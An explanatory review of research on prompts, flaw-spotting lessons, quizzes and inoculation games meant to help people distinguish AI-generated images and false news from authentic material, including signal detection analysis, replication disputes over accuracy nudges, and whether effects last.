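# Prompts and training that help people tell authentic from AI-generated media, and whether the effect lasts

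## What are these interventions, and how well do people judge without them?

AI-generated media are images, video, audio or text made wholly or mainly by an AI model. Authentic media are those that people photographed, recorded or wrote without one. They can be hard to tell apart, and researchers have tried to help people with prompts to stop and think, lists of telltale signs, quizzes with feedback, and short courses. Most of these experiments use still images, and few test people a second time.

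*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) uses an incident in England as its example of one misjudged image disrupting infrastructure. On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire and the southern Lake District. Nobody reported any damage, but a picture spread on social media that seemed to show the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster badly broken. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it. The stop delayed 32 passenger and freight services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025).

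Accounts differ on whether anyone at Network Rail believed the picture. According to the machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, the company mistook it for real. According to the rail minister, Hendy (2025), in *Railways*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, Network Rail treated it as an unconfirmed report. Its procedure is to slow or stop the trains and send people to look, while checking drivers' reports, cameras and the sensors that monitor its structures. On this account, the ninety-minute delay happened because Network Rail did not know whether the picture was real. Dismissing a genuine photograph of a broken bridge as AI could have done far more harm, so advice that merely made staff more suspicious of pictures would have been little help.

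### What the interventions ask of people

Researchers often classify this kind of help under AI literacy, the knowledge and skills a person needs to understand AI systems, use them, and critically judge both the systems and their output. Kamali and colleagues take their definition from Long and Magerko, who in 2020 also included the ability to communicate and collaborate with AI. Someone could have many of these skills and still be poor at spotting a generated photograph. The usual questionnaires would not reveal this gap, since most rely on people's ratings of themselves. Experiments on AI-generated media instead measure people's performance on one narrow part of AI literacy.

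The interventions can be sorted into nudges and boosts, two terms from behavioural science. A nudge steers behaviour by changing how a choice is presented, without forbidding anything or teaching a skill. An example is a pop-up message that asks people whether a picture is genuine before they share it. A boost, such as an hour of practice on example images, builds a skill that people can use later without help. A boost has therefore failed if its effect wears off within a week, while a nudge can succeed without a lasting effect as long as the prompt appears every time.

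The least demanding intervention is a prompt to pause and consider. It teaches users nothing new, and is based on the assumption that they could already judge better than they do if they were less hasty or inattentive.

Other interventions ask people to look for telltale signs, or artifacts, which are visible or audible flaws that reveal AI generation. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) sorts the flaws in pictures of people into five types: anatomical flaws, such as a hand with an extra finger; stylistic flaws, such as waxy skin; functional flaws, where an object could not work, such as a guitar with slack strings; violations of physics, such as shadows falling in different directions; and violations of social custom, such as bathing suits at a funeral. Teaching people these flaws helps only as long as generated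 images still contain them.

Other interventions rely on practice. People take a quiz in which they judge one item after another and find out whether each answer was right. The quiz doesn't have to point out any signs of AI generation. The hope is that people learn to notice differences through exposure, including some they couldn't put into words.

Source checking means asking who first posted a picture and whether independent sites carry the same thing, instead of examining the picture itself. Network Rail did a version of this with its drivers and cameras. The method does not depend on visible flaws, but it takes time and needs something to check against.

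Real programmes mix these approaches. In the 30-minute training that Kamali and colleagues gave to American intelligence analysts, an expert mostly pointed out signs of AI generation, using slides with 50 AI-generated and seven real images. The training also included checkpoints where the analysts tried the method on new examples, and a warning against relying too heavily on any single cue.

These interventions differ from labels on posts and automatic detectors, which give the user a verdict. Training is worthwhile mainly because such verdicts have so far been unreliable. Kamali and colleagues cite F1 scores of 0.41 to 0.77 for the leading open-source detectors on images collected from the open internet. (F1 combines the share of fakes that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct; a perfect detector scores 1.) Cropping, compression and resizing make detectors less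 accurate, and social media platforms routinely do these things to every picture that users upload. A detector built to recognise one family of image generators also tends to miss images made by the next. Better detectors may come. PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025) says the Microsoft team behind one of the large quizzes described below is building one that reportedly exceeds 95% accuracy, but adds that such tools have failed to materialise before.

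### How well people do without help

The clearest evidence of a trend comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports that US adults recognised about 71% of images from early versions of Midjourney, a popular image generator, but only 54% of images from models released since 2025. Random guessing would give 50%. Both figures are hit rates, meaning they cover only AI-generated images. A hit rate means little without the false alarm rate, the share of real photographs that people wrongly call AI, because someone who answered "AI" every time would have a hit rate of 100%. Still, the 17-point fall is large, and it is hard to explain without more realistic AI images, unless people became much more inclined to call any image real.

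The survey firm Conjointly got a similar result in a test that included real photographs. *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?* describes the test, from early September 2025, in which 301 US adults each judged six real images and six from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The firm had run earlier studies in June 2023 and October 2024. Its marketing manager, Davenport (2025), wrote in *Conjointly releases new study on consumer ability* that accuracy had fallen to chance by 2025. Six images are a small sample of what a model can produce, so the result is useful mainly because it agrees with Epoch AI's.

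Two much larger datasets give higher figures. From February 2024, Kamali and colleagues ran a public website where anyone could judge whether a picture was real or AI-generated. By the end of August, they had collected 749,828 judgements from 50,444 people. In the main phase, which ran until 22 June, 37,568 participants judged images from a set of 149 real photographs and 450 pictures made with Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. These generators are all diffusion models, which produce an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Participants correctly identified 76% of the AI-generated images and 74% of the real ones. Among those who judged at least ten pictures, 34% got nine or more of their first ten right, compared with the roughly 1% who would do so by guessing.

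In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues at Microsoft analysed about 287,000 judgements from an online game called "Real or Not". The more than 12,500 players, from around the world, were right 62% of the time.

Professionals are not clearly better at this before training. The 32 intelligence analysts whom Kamali and colleagues tested in 2024 scored 72% before their training, with unlimited time to look at pictures from the same collection as the website's. This makes it unsafe to assume that people who handle images for a living already have the skill. It doesn't show that expertise is worthless, because the group was small and about a third of the analysts had no experience of digital forensics.

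| Source | Who judged | Images and date | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamali and colleagues, website | 37,568 volunteers | 450 AI-generated, 149 real, all of people; February–June 2024 | 76% of AI-generated, 74% of real |
| Kamali and colleagues, analysts | 32 US intelligence analysts, before training | 97 pictures from the website's collection; 2024 | 72% overall |
| Roca and colleagues | Over 12,500 players of an online game | Portraits, natural and urban landscapes, among others; published 2025 | 62% overall |
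| Conjointly | 301 US adults | Six real, six from Gemini 2.5 Flash; September 2025 | About chance |
| Das | US adults | Early Midjourney models, then models released since 2025 | 71%, then 54%, of AI-generated |

### Why the figures disagree

Each of these numbers depends on what the researchers chose to show and how they showed it, so averaging them or reading the table as a steady decline would be a mistake.

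Kamali and colleagues made more than 3,000 pictures for their website and kept the 450 that looked most convincing. To measure the effect of this selection, they reran the text prompts for 39 of the chosen pictures at least 11 times each and showed visitors the unselected results. The hand-picked images were harder to recognise as AI-generated than 84% of the new ones. The team also excluded from the analysis every image that more than 90% of people judged correctly, which removed 68 AI-generated pictures and four real ones. Both decisions lower the score. Yet this study has the highest score for people without training, so selection cannot explain why it differs from Microsoft's 62%, and some other factor must more than offset the effect of selection.

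Subject matter is a likely explanation. Every picture on the Kamali website showed people, whereas Microsoft's players also judged landscapes and city views, and did badly on them. Portraits were the players' best category but among the hardest on the website, where 73% of the AI-generated ones were recognised, against 77% for full-length figures. The findings are compatible, since a face gives the viewer more clues than a landscape, and a whole body in a room gives more still. Kamali and colleagues conclude that accuracy rises with the complexity of the scene, but their averages only partly support this, because accuracy drops back to 73% for AI-generated pictures of unposed groups, the busiest scenes in the set. The pattern is clearer in the most deceptive tenth of the collection, which included 16% of the portraits and 3% of the AI-generated posed groups.

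Accuracy also depends on how long people look. After a visitor's first five pictures, the website showed each further one for a randomly chosen time. With one second to look, people correctly judged 72% of both the real and the AI-generated images. With five seconds, they got 77% right. Beyond five seconds, accuracy on real photographs stopped improving, but accuracy on AI-generated images rose to 80% at ten seconds and 82% at twenty. Some pictures showed much larger gains, including one that went from 27% correct at a glance to 70% after twenty seconds. Someone scrolling through a feed is probably closer to the one-second condition than to the analysts' unlimited time, so most test scores are likely to overstate everyday performance. The result also gives some support to prompts to pause, because it shows that looking longer can help even untrained viewers. But these people already knew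 they were taking a test, and creating that awareness is a large part of what a prompt would have to do.

How well people recognise AI images seems to depend more on the model's age than on its maker. Among portraits, the website's visitors recognised 76% of those from Midjourney, 74% from Stable Diffusion and 73% from Firefly, three rival products of the same period. Those differences are small compared with Epoch AI's drop from 71% to 54% across model generations. The Microsoft researchers, quoted by PetaPixel, caution that the look of a model's pictures comes from its training data, while the architecture only determines how well the model imitates that data. The 2024 scores are for pictures that newer models have since improved on. An expert quoted in CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* says that distorted fingers and similar flaws have largely disappeared.

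The participants also differed. People who seek out a website or game about detecting fakes are presumably more interested in the subject than the average adult, and perhaps better at spotting them. No study varied all of these factors at once, so nobody knows how much each contributes to the difference between 54% and 76%.

People had trouble with real photographs in the image studies too. On the Kamali website, 72% of those who judged the most misleading real photograph mistook it for AI-generated. PetaPixel reports that some of the hardest images in Microsoft's game were real photographs with odd features such as unusual lighting.

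Kamali and colleagues review earlier research in which people were much better than chance at recognising manipulated videos of faces, possibly because movement gives extra clues, but could not tell 20-second recordings of AI voices from human ones. With text, people tend to rely on rules of thumb that don't work, such as treating grammatical errors as a sign of AI.

### Is there room for help?

Low scores alone do not show that training could raise them, because the images may contain no clues that a viewer could use. But there are signs that untrained people miss visible clues. Kamali and colleagues invited visitors to explain why they thought an image was AI-generated, and received 34,675 comments. About 61% mentioned anatomy, and only 21% mentioned functional flaws, meaning objects that could not work. When the researchers examined the 218 harder AI-generated images themselves, they found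 functional flaws in 59% and anatomical ones in 51%. The comparison is rough because a language model sorted the comments, which also covered easier images. Even so, many people seem to check anatomy and overlook functional flaws.

People may not feel they need instruction, either. Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content* reports that 57% of 1,509 US adults surveyed in the summer of 2025 were at least somewhat confident that they could recognise AI-generated text, images or video. In Conjointly's test, where accuracy was no better than guessing, 42% felt confident or extremely confident.

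The case for these interventions therefore rests on two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that, straight after a prompt, lesson or quiz, people tell AI-generated from authentic items better than they otherwise would, and don't just call more items fake. The second is that the improvement lasts, so that people still do better weeks or months later, without assistance and on items they have never seen. People may forget what they learned, but even someone who remembers every sign from a 2024 course could still do no better than chance today, because AI-generated pictures have changed.

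## How is better judgement measured?

The hit rate (H) is the share of AI-generated items that people catch, and the false alarm rate (F) is the share of authentic items that they wrongly call AI-generated. H can rise because people judge better or just because they are more suspicious, so researchers have to read it together with F.

Ideally, training would raise H without raising F. In practice both often rise, and then it is hard to tell just by looking at the numbers whether people have learned anything. Psychologists' standard method for working this out is signal detection theory.

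### Sensitivity and the response criterion

The theory assumes that every picture gives the viewer some impression of artificiality. AI-generated pictures make a stronger impression on average, but some real photographs look more artificial than some generated ones. The viewer settles on a cut-off and calls everything above it fake.

Suppose that the impressions from each kind of picture form a bell curve, and that the two curves are equally wide. Two short formulas then turn H and F into a measure of skill and a measure of readiness to say "fake":

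d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into the point on a standard bell curve below which that percentage of the area lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Changes near the ends of the percentage scale have a larger effect, so going from 94% to 99% raises z about six times as much as going from 50% to 55%.

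In the formulas, z(H) is the distance by which the average AI-generated picture lies above the viewer's cut-off. z(F) is the same distance for the average real photograph, and it is usually negative because most real photographs fall below the cut-off. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) removes the cut-off and leaves the distance between the two averages, which is the sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"). It is 0 for someone who can't tell the two kinds apart. The response criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the averages. It is positive for a viewer who is reluctant to say "fake" and negative for one who says it readily.

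Plain accuracy mixes up the ability to tell real from fake with the tendency to answer "fake". On a test with equal numbers of real and AI-generated pictures, a person with a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16% gets 84% of the answers right. A person with rates of 98% and 50% gets only 74% right. Yet d′ is about 2 for both. The second person scores lower because they are much more inclined to answer "fake".

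Sensitivity still depends on the pictures as well as the person, so a fair comparison needs groups that judged the same images. A test can also be designed to remove the effect of the criterion. In some of their experiments, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025, *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*) showed participants a real and a generated face side by side and asked which was generated. Participants couldn't answer "fake" to both, so a general readiness to say "fake" didn't affect their scores. However, such a test can't show whether training has made people more suspicious, and people rarely see pictures in such pairs outside a test.

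### A worked example

In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) gave some US adults a short lesson that used annotated examples to show common flaws in AI-generated images. (They use "deepfake" for any AI-generated image.) In a test straight afterwards, these adults recognised 74.3% of the AI-generated images and wrongly called 20.0% of the real photographs fake. The figures for an untrained group were 61.3% and 16.0%.

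For the untrained group, z(61.3%) is 0.29 and z(16.0%) is −0.99, so d′ is about 1.28 and c is about 0.35. For the group that saw the examples, z(74.3%) is 0.65 and z(20.0%) is −0.84, so d′ is about 1.49 and c is about 0.09. The group that saw the examples had higher sensitivity (d′) but also a lower criterion (c), so part of the 13-point gain in hits came from a greater readiness to say "fake".

The same model gives a rough estimate of how large that part was. If the lesson had moved only the cut-off and left d′ at 1.28, the hit rate would have risen to about 71% and the false alarm rate to about 23%. If it had improved only sensitivity, the rates would have been about 65% and 14%. By this estimate, most of the extra hits came from the moved cut-off. The gain in sensitivity shows up partly in the false alarm rate, which rose less than it would have if only the cut-off had moved.

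These calculations use each group's average rates, not individual data, so they are only an illustration. Because z is not a straight-line conversion, the d′ of a group's average rates can differ from the average d′ of its members. Calculating d′ for each person is also difficult here, because each person judged only five real photographs in a test. Many probably made no false alarms, and z(0%) is minus infinity. Analysts usually avoid this problem by adding a small amount to everyone's counts.

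A shift in the cut-off is not always bad. The untrained group leaned towards "real", while the people who saw the examples had almost no leaning either way. But sometimes the cut-off shifts without any gain in sensitivity. When Geissler and colleagues repeated the study on a second sample, people who had played a short flaw-spotting game had a hit rate of 77.7%, compared with 68.5% for the untrained, but their false alarm rate was also higher, at 25.2% compared with 16.7%. Sensitivity (d′) was therefore about the same in both groups, at roughly 1.43 for the players and 1.45 for the untrained.

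The two measures also help with comparisons between studies, because hit rates can differ widely even when sensitivity is nearly the same. Visitors to the website that Kamali and colleagues ran in 2024 recognised 76% of AI-generated pictures, about 15 points more than the untrained group here. But they also misjudged 26% of the real ones, so their d′ was about 1.35, close to the untrained group's 1.28. The two groups saw different pictures, so these results can't show which group was better at judging them.

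### What happens when fakes are rare

Two thirds of the images in this test were AI-generated. With that mix, overall accuracy was about 69% in the untrained group and 76% in the group that saw the examples. The results change if AI-generated images are scarce, as they may be in a family chat or a newspaper archive. Suppose they make up 5% of what someone sees, and the hit and false alarm rates stay the same.

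| | Untrained | Shown annotated examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 61.3% | 74.3% |
| False alarm rate | 16.0% | 20.0% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.28 | 1.49 |
| Criterion, c | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Overall accuracy if two thirds of images are AI-generated | 69% | 76% |
| Overall accuracy if 5% are AI-generated | 83% | 80% |
| Share of "fake" verdicts that are right, if 5% are AI-generated | 17% | 16% |

Out of 1,000 images, 50 would then be AI-generated and 950 real. Untrained viewers would catch about 31 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 152 real photographs. Viewers who had seen the examples would catch about 37 and wrongly flag about 190. In both groups, only about one in six images judged fake would actually be AI-generated, and the lesson would lower overall accuracy from 83% to 80%. At these rates, the lesson improves accuracy only when more than about 23% of the images are AI-generated.

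The calculation probably exaggerates the harm in one respect, because people who know that they are taking a test full of fakes may say "fake" more readily than they would at home. Overall accuracy is also a poor goal when fakes are rare, since someone who called every picture real would be right 95% of the time but catch no fakes. The harm from a false alarm depends largely on what people do next. Looking up the pictures behind 38 extra false alarms would take some time, but dismissing a real picture could do serious harm, as Network Rail might have done if it had dismissed a genuine photograph of a broken bridge.

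### The dispute over misinformation games

The best-known argument over whether training taught a skill or only suspicion is about news headlines, not AI-generated pictures. *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* are free browser games in which players spread misinformation to win followers or likes, and learn techniques such as inventing conspiracy theories and quoting fake experts. The designers call this inoculation because they think a weakened dose of manipulation makes people resistant to the real thing. In the early studies, people rated the reliability of headlines before and after playing, and on the whole they trusted false headlines less afterwards. But one of these studies collected ratings of true headlines and never reported them, and another left them out of its main analysis.

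Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed ratings of true and fake headlines from five published papers. Most participants had used a scale from 1 to 7, so the researchers could treat each point as a possible cut-off, calculate the hit and false-alarm rates at each one, and plot these pairs as a curve. The area under the curve is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who never confuses the two kinds of headline. Like d′, it measures how well people tell the two kinds apart, but it doesn't assume two bell curves of equal width.

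The area grew by 0.17 standard deviations among people who played one of the games and by 0.09 in the comparison groups, who played Tetris or nothing. That difference of 0.08 could easily be due to chance. Readiness to call headlines false rose by 0.57 standard deviations among players and 0.16 in the comparison groups, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games made people more suspicious of headlines in general, with little or no effect on their ability to tell true from false.

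Belief in false headlines often fell more than belief in true ones after people played the games, but this doesn't show that they got better at telling the two apart, because moving the cut-off alone can produce a similar gap. In the picture example above, it would have raised hits by over nine points and false alarms by only seven, with no change in sensitivity.

Four teams of students at the University of Victoria in Canada independently tested *Bad News*. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) report in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* that 353 undergraduates rated 24 false and eight true tweets, then played either *Bad News* or Tetris and rated the tweets again. Playing *Bad News* reduced belief in the false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and in the true ones by 0.51, but did not change sensitivity, the ability to tell true tweets from false ones.

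In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments on games and videos, with 37,025 participants. They found that both formats helped participants tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Stafford says this result shifted his view towards thinking that inoculation works, but he cautions that all 33 experiments come from one extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of them does not strengthen the evidence.

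The question is still open. A non-significant difference of 0.08, based on eight groups of players and five comparison groups, cannot rule out a small benefit. The large reanalysis also does not explain why the Canadian students only became more distrustful. Part of the reason may be that players learn how to deceive but learn little about what trustworthy news looks like. *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation* (2024) reports that *Bad News* and a similar game worked better when researchers added exercises with feedback, mainly because players became more accurate on real news. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the Bad News Game*, call that improvement negligible.

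This evidence doesn't show that lessons on AI-generated pictures only make people more suspicious, because headlines lack visual clues such as extra fingers and people may approach them differently. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles and found that people judging news already err towards scepticism. The untrained group in the picture test erred towards accepting pictures as real. Training that makes people answer "fake" more often could therefore correct a bias with pictures but worsen one with news, so a study has to report both sensitivity and criterion.

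### What a sound study needs

The first requirement is an untrained control group, formed by random assignment. People's answers can change between two tests for reasons other than training, such as tiredness or practice. In one of the *Go Viral!* experiments that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed, players were better at telling true headlines from false ones a week after the game than before it. So were people who had played Tetris instead, apparently because the follow-up headlines were easier. Without the Tetris group, the improvement would have looked like a lasting benefit of the game. A stricter control group would see the same material as the trained group for the same length of time, but without the instruction.

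The test also needs new items, since people may remember the answers to old ones. One set of items may be easier than another, so half the participants should get set A first and the other half set B. An earlier study of about 1,000 people in India found a clear gain in discrimination after *Bad News*, but everyone saw the same set of headlines before the game and the same second set after it. Seabrooke and colleagues used those headlines with 150 Indian participants, swapped the order for about half of them, and found no gain.

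A test should contain many real items and many fake ones. The Indian study used only two true headlines in each test, so one unusual headline could strongly affect the result. Five real photographs are not many either, because each one that a person judges to be fake raises their false alarm rate by 20 percentage points.

To find out whether a skill lasts, researchers have to retest both the trained group and the control group, without help, after days or weeks. Extra tests in between can distort the result. In one experiment with the game *Bad News*, players who took tests right after playing and again one, five and 13 weeks later remained more suspicious throughout. In a second experiment, with a single follow-up at nine weeks, the added suspicion was no longer detectable. The repeated testing in the first experiment may have sustained the effect.

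Confidence and behaviour matter as well as accuracy. A lesson that raises confidence more than skill could leave people worse off, because they would check less. Geissler and colleagues asked participants how confident they were and whether they would share each picture on social media. Both questions are worth asking, but what people say they would share may differ from what they do share. A better measure of behaviour would record what people share, report or look up when they haven't been told they are being tested.

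In a large sample, even a trivial improvement can be statistically significant, so the size of an effect matters as much as its existence. A small or noisy study will often miss real harm, so it is a mistake to treat a failure to find harm as evidence that there is none. Some researchers therefore use an equivalence test. They decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then calculate the range of differences that fits the data. They can say there was no meaningful effect only if the whole range lies within the limits they set.

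Geissler and colleagues set their limits at five percentage points either way. For accuracy on real photographs, the range for the annotated examples ran from about 1.3 points better than the untrained group to 9.2 points worse, so the examples could have done no harm or nearly twice as much as the limit allows. By the rule in the paper's methods section, this result is inconclusive, yet they count their hypothesis of no added scepticism as supported. In the worked example, if the false alarm rate had really risen by 9.2 points, to about 25%, and the hit rate was still 74.3%, d′ would be about 1.32, barely above the untrained group's 1.28.

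## Do prompts to stop and think help?

The simplest prompt is a question that appears before someone shares a post, such as "Is this accurate?" or "Could this be AI-generated?" Other versions impose a short delay or an extra click, or remind people to check a claim elsewhere. These nudges only have to improve the decision people are about to make. Researchers have tested them mostly on news headlines, where the effect is small and other teams have had some trouble reproducing it.

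### The theory behind the prompts

*Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022) starts from surveys in which people asked to rate the accuracy of headlines are often good at telling true from false. Truth makes little difference to whether other people say they would share the same headlines. Their answers depend much more on whether a headline suits their politics.

The proposed explanation is inattention. Most people can recognise many false headlines and would rather not share them. But a feed mixes news with family photos and cat videos and shows how many friends liked each post, so people think about those things instead of whether a headline is true. A prompt reminds them to consider whether it is true, and they can then recognise more of the false headlines and choose not to share them.

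Pennycook and Rand also put this as a formula for how much a person expects to gain from sharing a post, x:

U(x) = −a₁β_F F(x) + a₂β₂C₂(x) + … + a_kβ_kC_k(x)

F(x) stands for whether the post is false or misleading, and the C terms stand for its other qualities, such as humour or political slant. Each β is how much the person cares about one of these qualities. Each a is 1 if the person is thinking about that quality and 0 otherwise, and only a few can be 1 at once. Someone who hates spreading falsehoods has a large β_F, but if a₁ is 0, the first term is 0 and they may still share the post. The prompt should make a₁ more likely to be 1 and leave every β unchanged.

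Some of the evidence fits this well. Asking people at the start how funny or entertaining headlines were did not change what they later said they would share, so the question apparently has to be about accuracy. Accuracy prompts also did not lead people to say that accuracy mattered more to them. If most people shared false news knowingly, to cause trouble, a reminder about accuracy should make no difference.

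However, the formula contains F(x) itself, not the person's guess about it, so using it means assuming that anyone who stops to consider whether a post is false can tell. This is a reasonable simplification for an absurd headline, but it may be wrong for a realistic AI-generated photograph.

### What prompts did to the sharing of headlines

In a typical experiment, some participants first rate the accuracy of one neutral headline, which researchers may present as a pretest for another study. Everyone then sees a series of true and false headlines and says how likely they would be to share each one.

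Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled all 20 experiments of this kind that their group ran in the United States between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. Eleven of the 20 had never been published, so the result does not depend on selective publication by the group. On a scale from 0 to 100, average willingness to share false headlines was 34.1 without a prompt and 30.9 with one. For true headlines, it was 39.6 without a prompt and 40.4 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

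Pennycook and Rand describe this as a 72% increase in "sharing discernment", their term for the gap between people's willingness to share true headlines and false ones. The percentage is large mainly because the gap was only about five points out of 100 to begin with, and the prompts added about four. But willingness to share true headlines did not fall, so the prompts probably didn't just make people more suspicious.

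The group also studied what people actually share, in a field experiment on Twitter that Pennycook and Rand describe in their review. The subjects had shared articles from Breitbart or Infowars, two highly partisan websites that publish misleading content. The researchers set up harmless-looking automated accounts, with names such as "CookingBot", and sent a private message to the users who followed them back, asking how accurate they thought one neutral headline was. Each user received the message on a randomly chosen date, so the researchers could compare users who had just received it with others who were still waiting. Very few people replied, but in the 24 hours after the message, recipients shared news from more trustworthy sources on average. The users didn't know that they were in an experiment, so they can't have been trying to please the researchers. However, the study measured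 the trustworthiness of the websites that people linked to, not whether each post was true.

Larger trials with advertisements found modest effects too. In *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, Lin, Garro and colleagues (2024) studied people who had recently shared misinformation. On Facebook, these users were 2.6% less likely to share any in the hour after seeing an advert that prompted them to think about accuracy. On Twitter, three adverts a day for more than a week reduced the probability of sharing low-quality content by 3.7% to 6.3% among active users. Effects of this size could matter to a platform with hundreds of millions of users, but they would change the behaviour of very few individuals.

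### The disputed replications

The best-known challenge is *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* (Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden, 2021), which repeated a 2020 experiment by Pennycook and colleagues on headlines about COVID-19. In the original, the difference between willingness to share true and false headlines was 0.05 standard deviations without a prompt and 0.14 with one. The first round of the replication, with 701 participants, had a 90% chance of detecting an effect three quarters the size of the original, but found none. The rules of the replication programme then called for a second round. Across all 1,583 participants, the difference was 0.10 standard deviations without a prompt and 0.14 with one. The prompt's effect was statistically significant, but the test did not correct for analysing the data twice.

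Both teams scored answers the same way, so their results can be put on one scale. The last column below shows how many points, out of 100, a prompt added to the gap between true and false headlines.

| Source | Data | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and Rand, all prompts | 20 experiments | 3.8 |
| Pennycook and Rand, rating a single headline | 14 experiments | 3.4 |
| Pennycook and Rand, more representative samples | 13 experiments | 3.0 |
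| Roozenbeek and colleagues, first round | 701 people | 0.5 (may be chance) |
| Roozenbeek and colleagues, both rounds | 1,583 people | 1.5 |

The replication's 95% confidence interval ran from about 0.3 to 2.7 points, so even its upper end was below the average in every pooled row. Roozenbeek and colleagues suggest several reasons for the smaller effect. They ran their study later in the pandemic, when people may have become better at recognising false claims about the virus without help. They also recruited from a different survey company and had to replace a few outdated headlines. The effect varied a good deal between Pennycook and Rand's own experiments too, so a weak result in one study is not very surprising.

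The teams also disagreed about how the prompt works. In the 2020 experiment, it mainly made people more willing to share true headlines, although the researchers had predicted it would make them less willing to share false ones. The replication found the predicted drop for false headlines, but willingness to share true ones also fell, by about half as much. The drop for true headlines could be chance, but if it was real, part of the prompt's effect was to make people reluctant to share anything.

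In their pooled analysis of 20 experiments, Pennycook and Rand found that the prompts reduced the sharing of false headlines without affecting the sharing of true ones. The replication had found no significant effect among people who passed all of its attention checks, but in the pooled data the effect was larger among attentive participants, and inattentive ones showed no clear benefit. However, Pennycook and Rand measured attentiveness after the prompt, which makes this comparison less reliable.

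Two teams of researchers also disagreed over whether prompts work for Republicans, and they analysed 21 experiments together in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*. They ran the analysis in 70 ways, and prompts improved Republicans' and conservatives' sharing every time. The effect differed significantly between the parties in half of the analyses that compared them. It was weaker for Republicans when the prompt was to rate a single headline, the version that mattered most to one of the teams.

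Other groups have had mixed results. FORRT's *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists three later checks of the 2020 study, two with mixed results and one with no outcome given. According to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, accuracy prompts had no effect on a sample of US conservatives and Spanish far-right voters. The effect on headlines is probably real, but small enough that a single study can miss it, and stronger for some people than others.

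### Do the effects fade?

If a prompt works only by redirecting attention, its effect should end when attention moves on. In an exploratory analysis of their survey, Roozenbeek and colleagues found hints that the benefit was concentrated in the first few of the 30 headlines. Pennycook and Rand recorded headline order in eight experiments with 10,236 participants. The prompt added 6.5 points to the gap in the first four headlines and 4.5 points in the rest. The effect may therefore fade somewhat early on, but most of it lasted through the 20 to 30 headlines of a session.

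A session like this takes minutes. The Twitter experiment covered 24 hours but was too small to detect a longer effect. Pennycook and Rand see little reason to expect the effect to last, and they recommend repeating the prompts.

Repeating prompts could strengthen or weaken their effect. In the pooled analysis, rating a single headline increased the gap by 60%, while combining that task with further prompts increased it by 101%. These figures come from different experiments, and some of the combinations also told people whether their ratings were right, which is closer to practice with feedback than to a reminder. Over longer periods, people may start to ignore a message they see every day. According to the American Psychological Association's statement, nudges seem to become less effective the more often people see them, though it is unclear whether this applies to every kind. The Twitter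 adverts still had an effect with more than a week of daily exposure, which is some evidence that the effect doesn't fade very quickly.

The fading of a prompt's effect matters more when false posts are rare. Many surveys show participants equal numbers of true and false headlines, so they see several false ones soon after the prompt. In an ordinary feed, the effect could be gone before the first false post appears. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* (2024) tested this with a deliberately strong prompt, which reminded people about accuracy and told them that more than 80% of US adults think it very important to share only accurate content. The prompt still worked when misinformation was scarce, but this result may not extend to the much weaker prompts in most other experiments.

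### Why realistic AI images are a harder case

Geissler and colleagues object that accuracy prompts rely on people being able to judge accuracy once they think about it, which they often can't do with AI-generated images.

The headline experiments suggest that prompts would be least useful against the most convincing fakes. Pennycook and Rand found a very strong correlation (0.77) between how accurate a headline seemed to people and how much the prompt changed its sharing. Prompts discouraged people from sharing headlines that looked implausible but had little effect on those that looked true, which supports the theory of inattention. The American Psychological Association's statement also mentions that nudges may work less well for persuasive misinformation.

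The size of the problem depends on the images. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people recognised 58% of AI-generated images of everyday life and mistook 20% of the real ones for AI-generated. For images of what the paper calls special scenarios, the figures were 40% and 21%. At these rates, even an ideal prompt that made everyone examine every image and hold back whatever they judged to be AI-generated would miss 42% of the AI-generated everyday images and 60% of the special ones, and would stop about a fifth of the real images in both groups. If people did no better than chance, as in Conjointly's 2025 test, the prompt would stop real and AI-generated images at the same rate, so it would not help.

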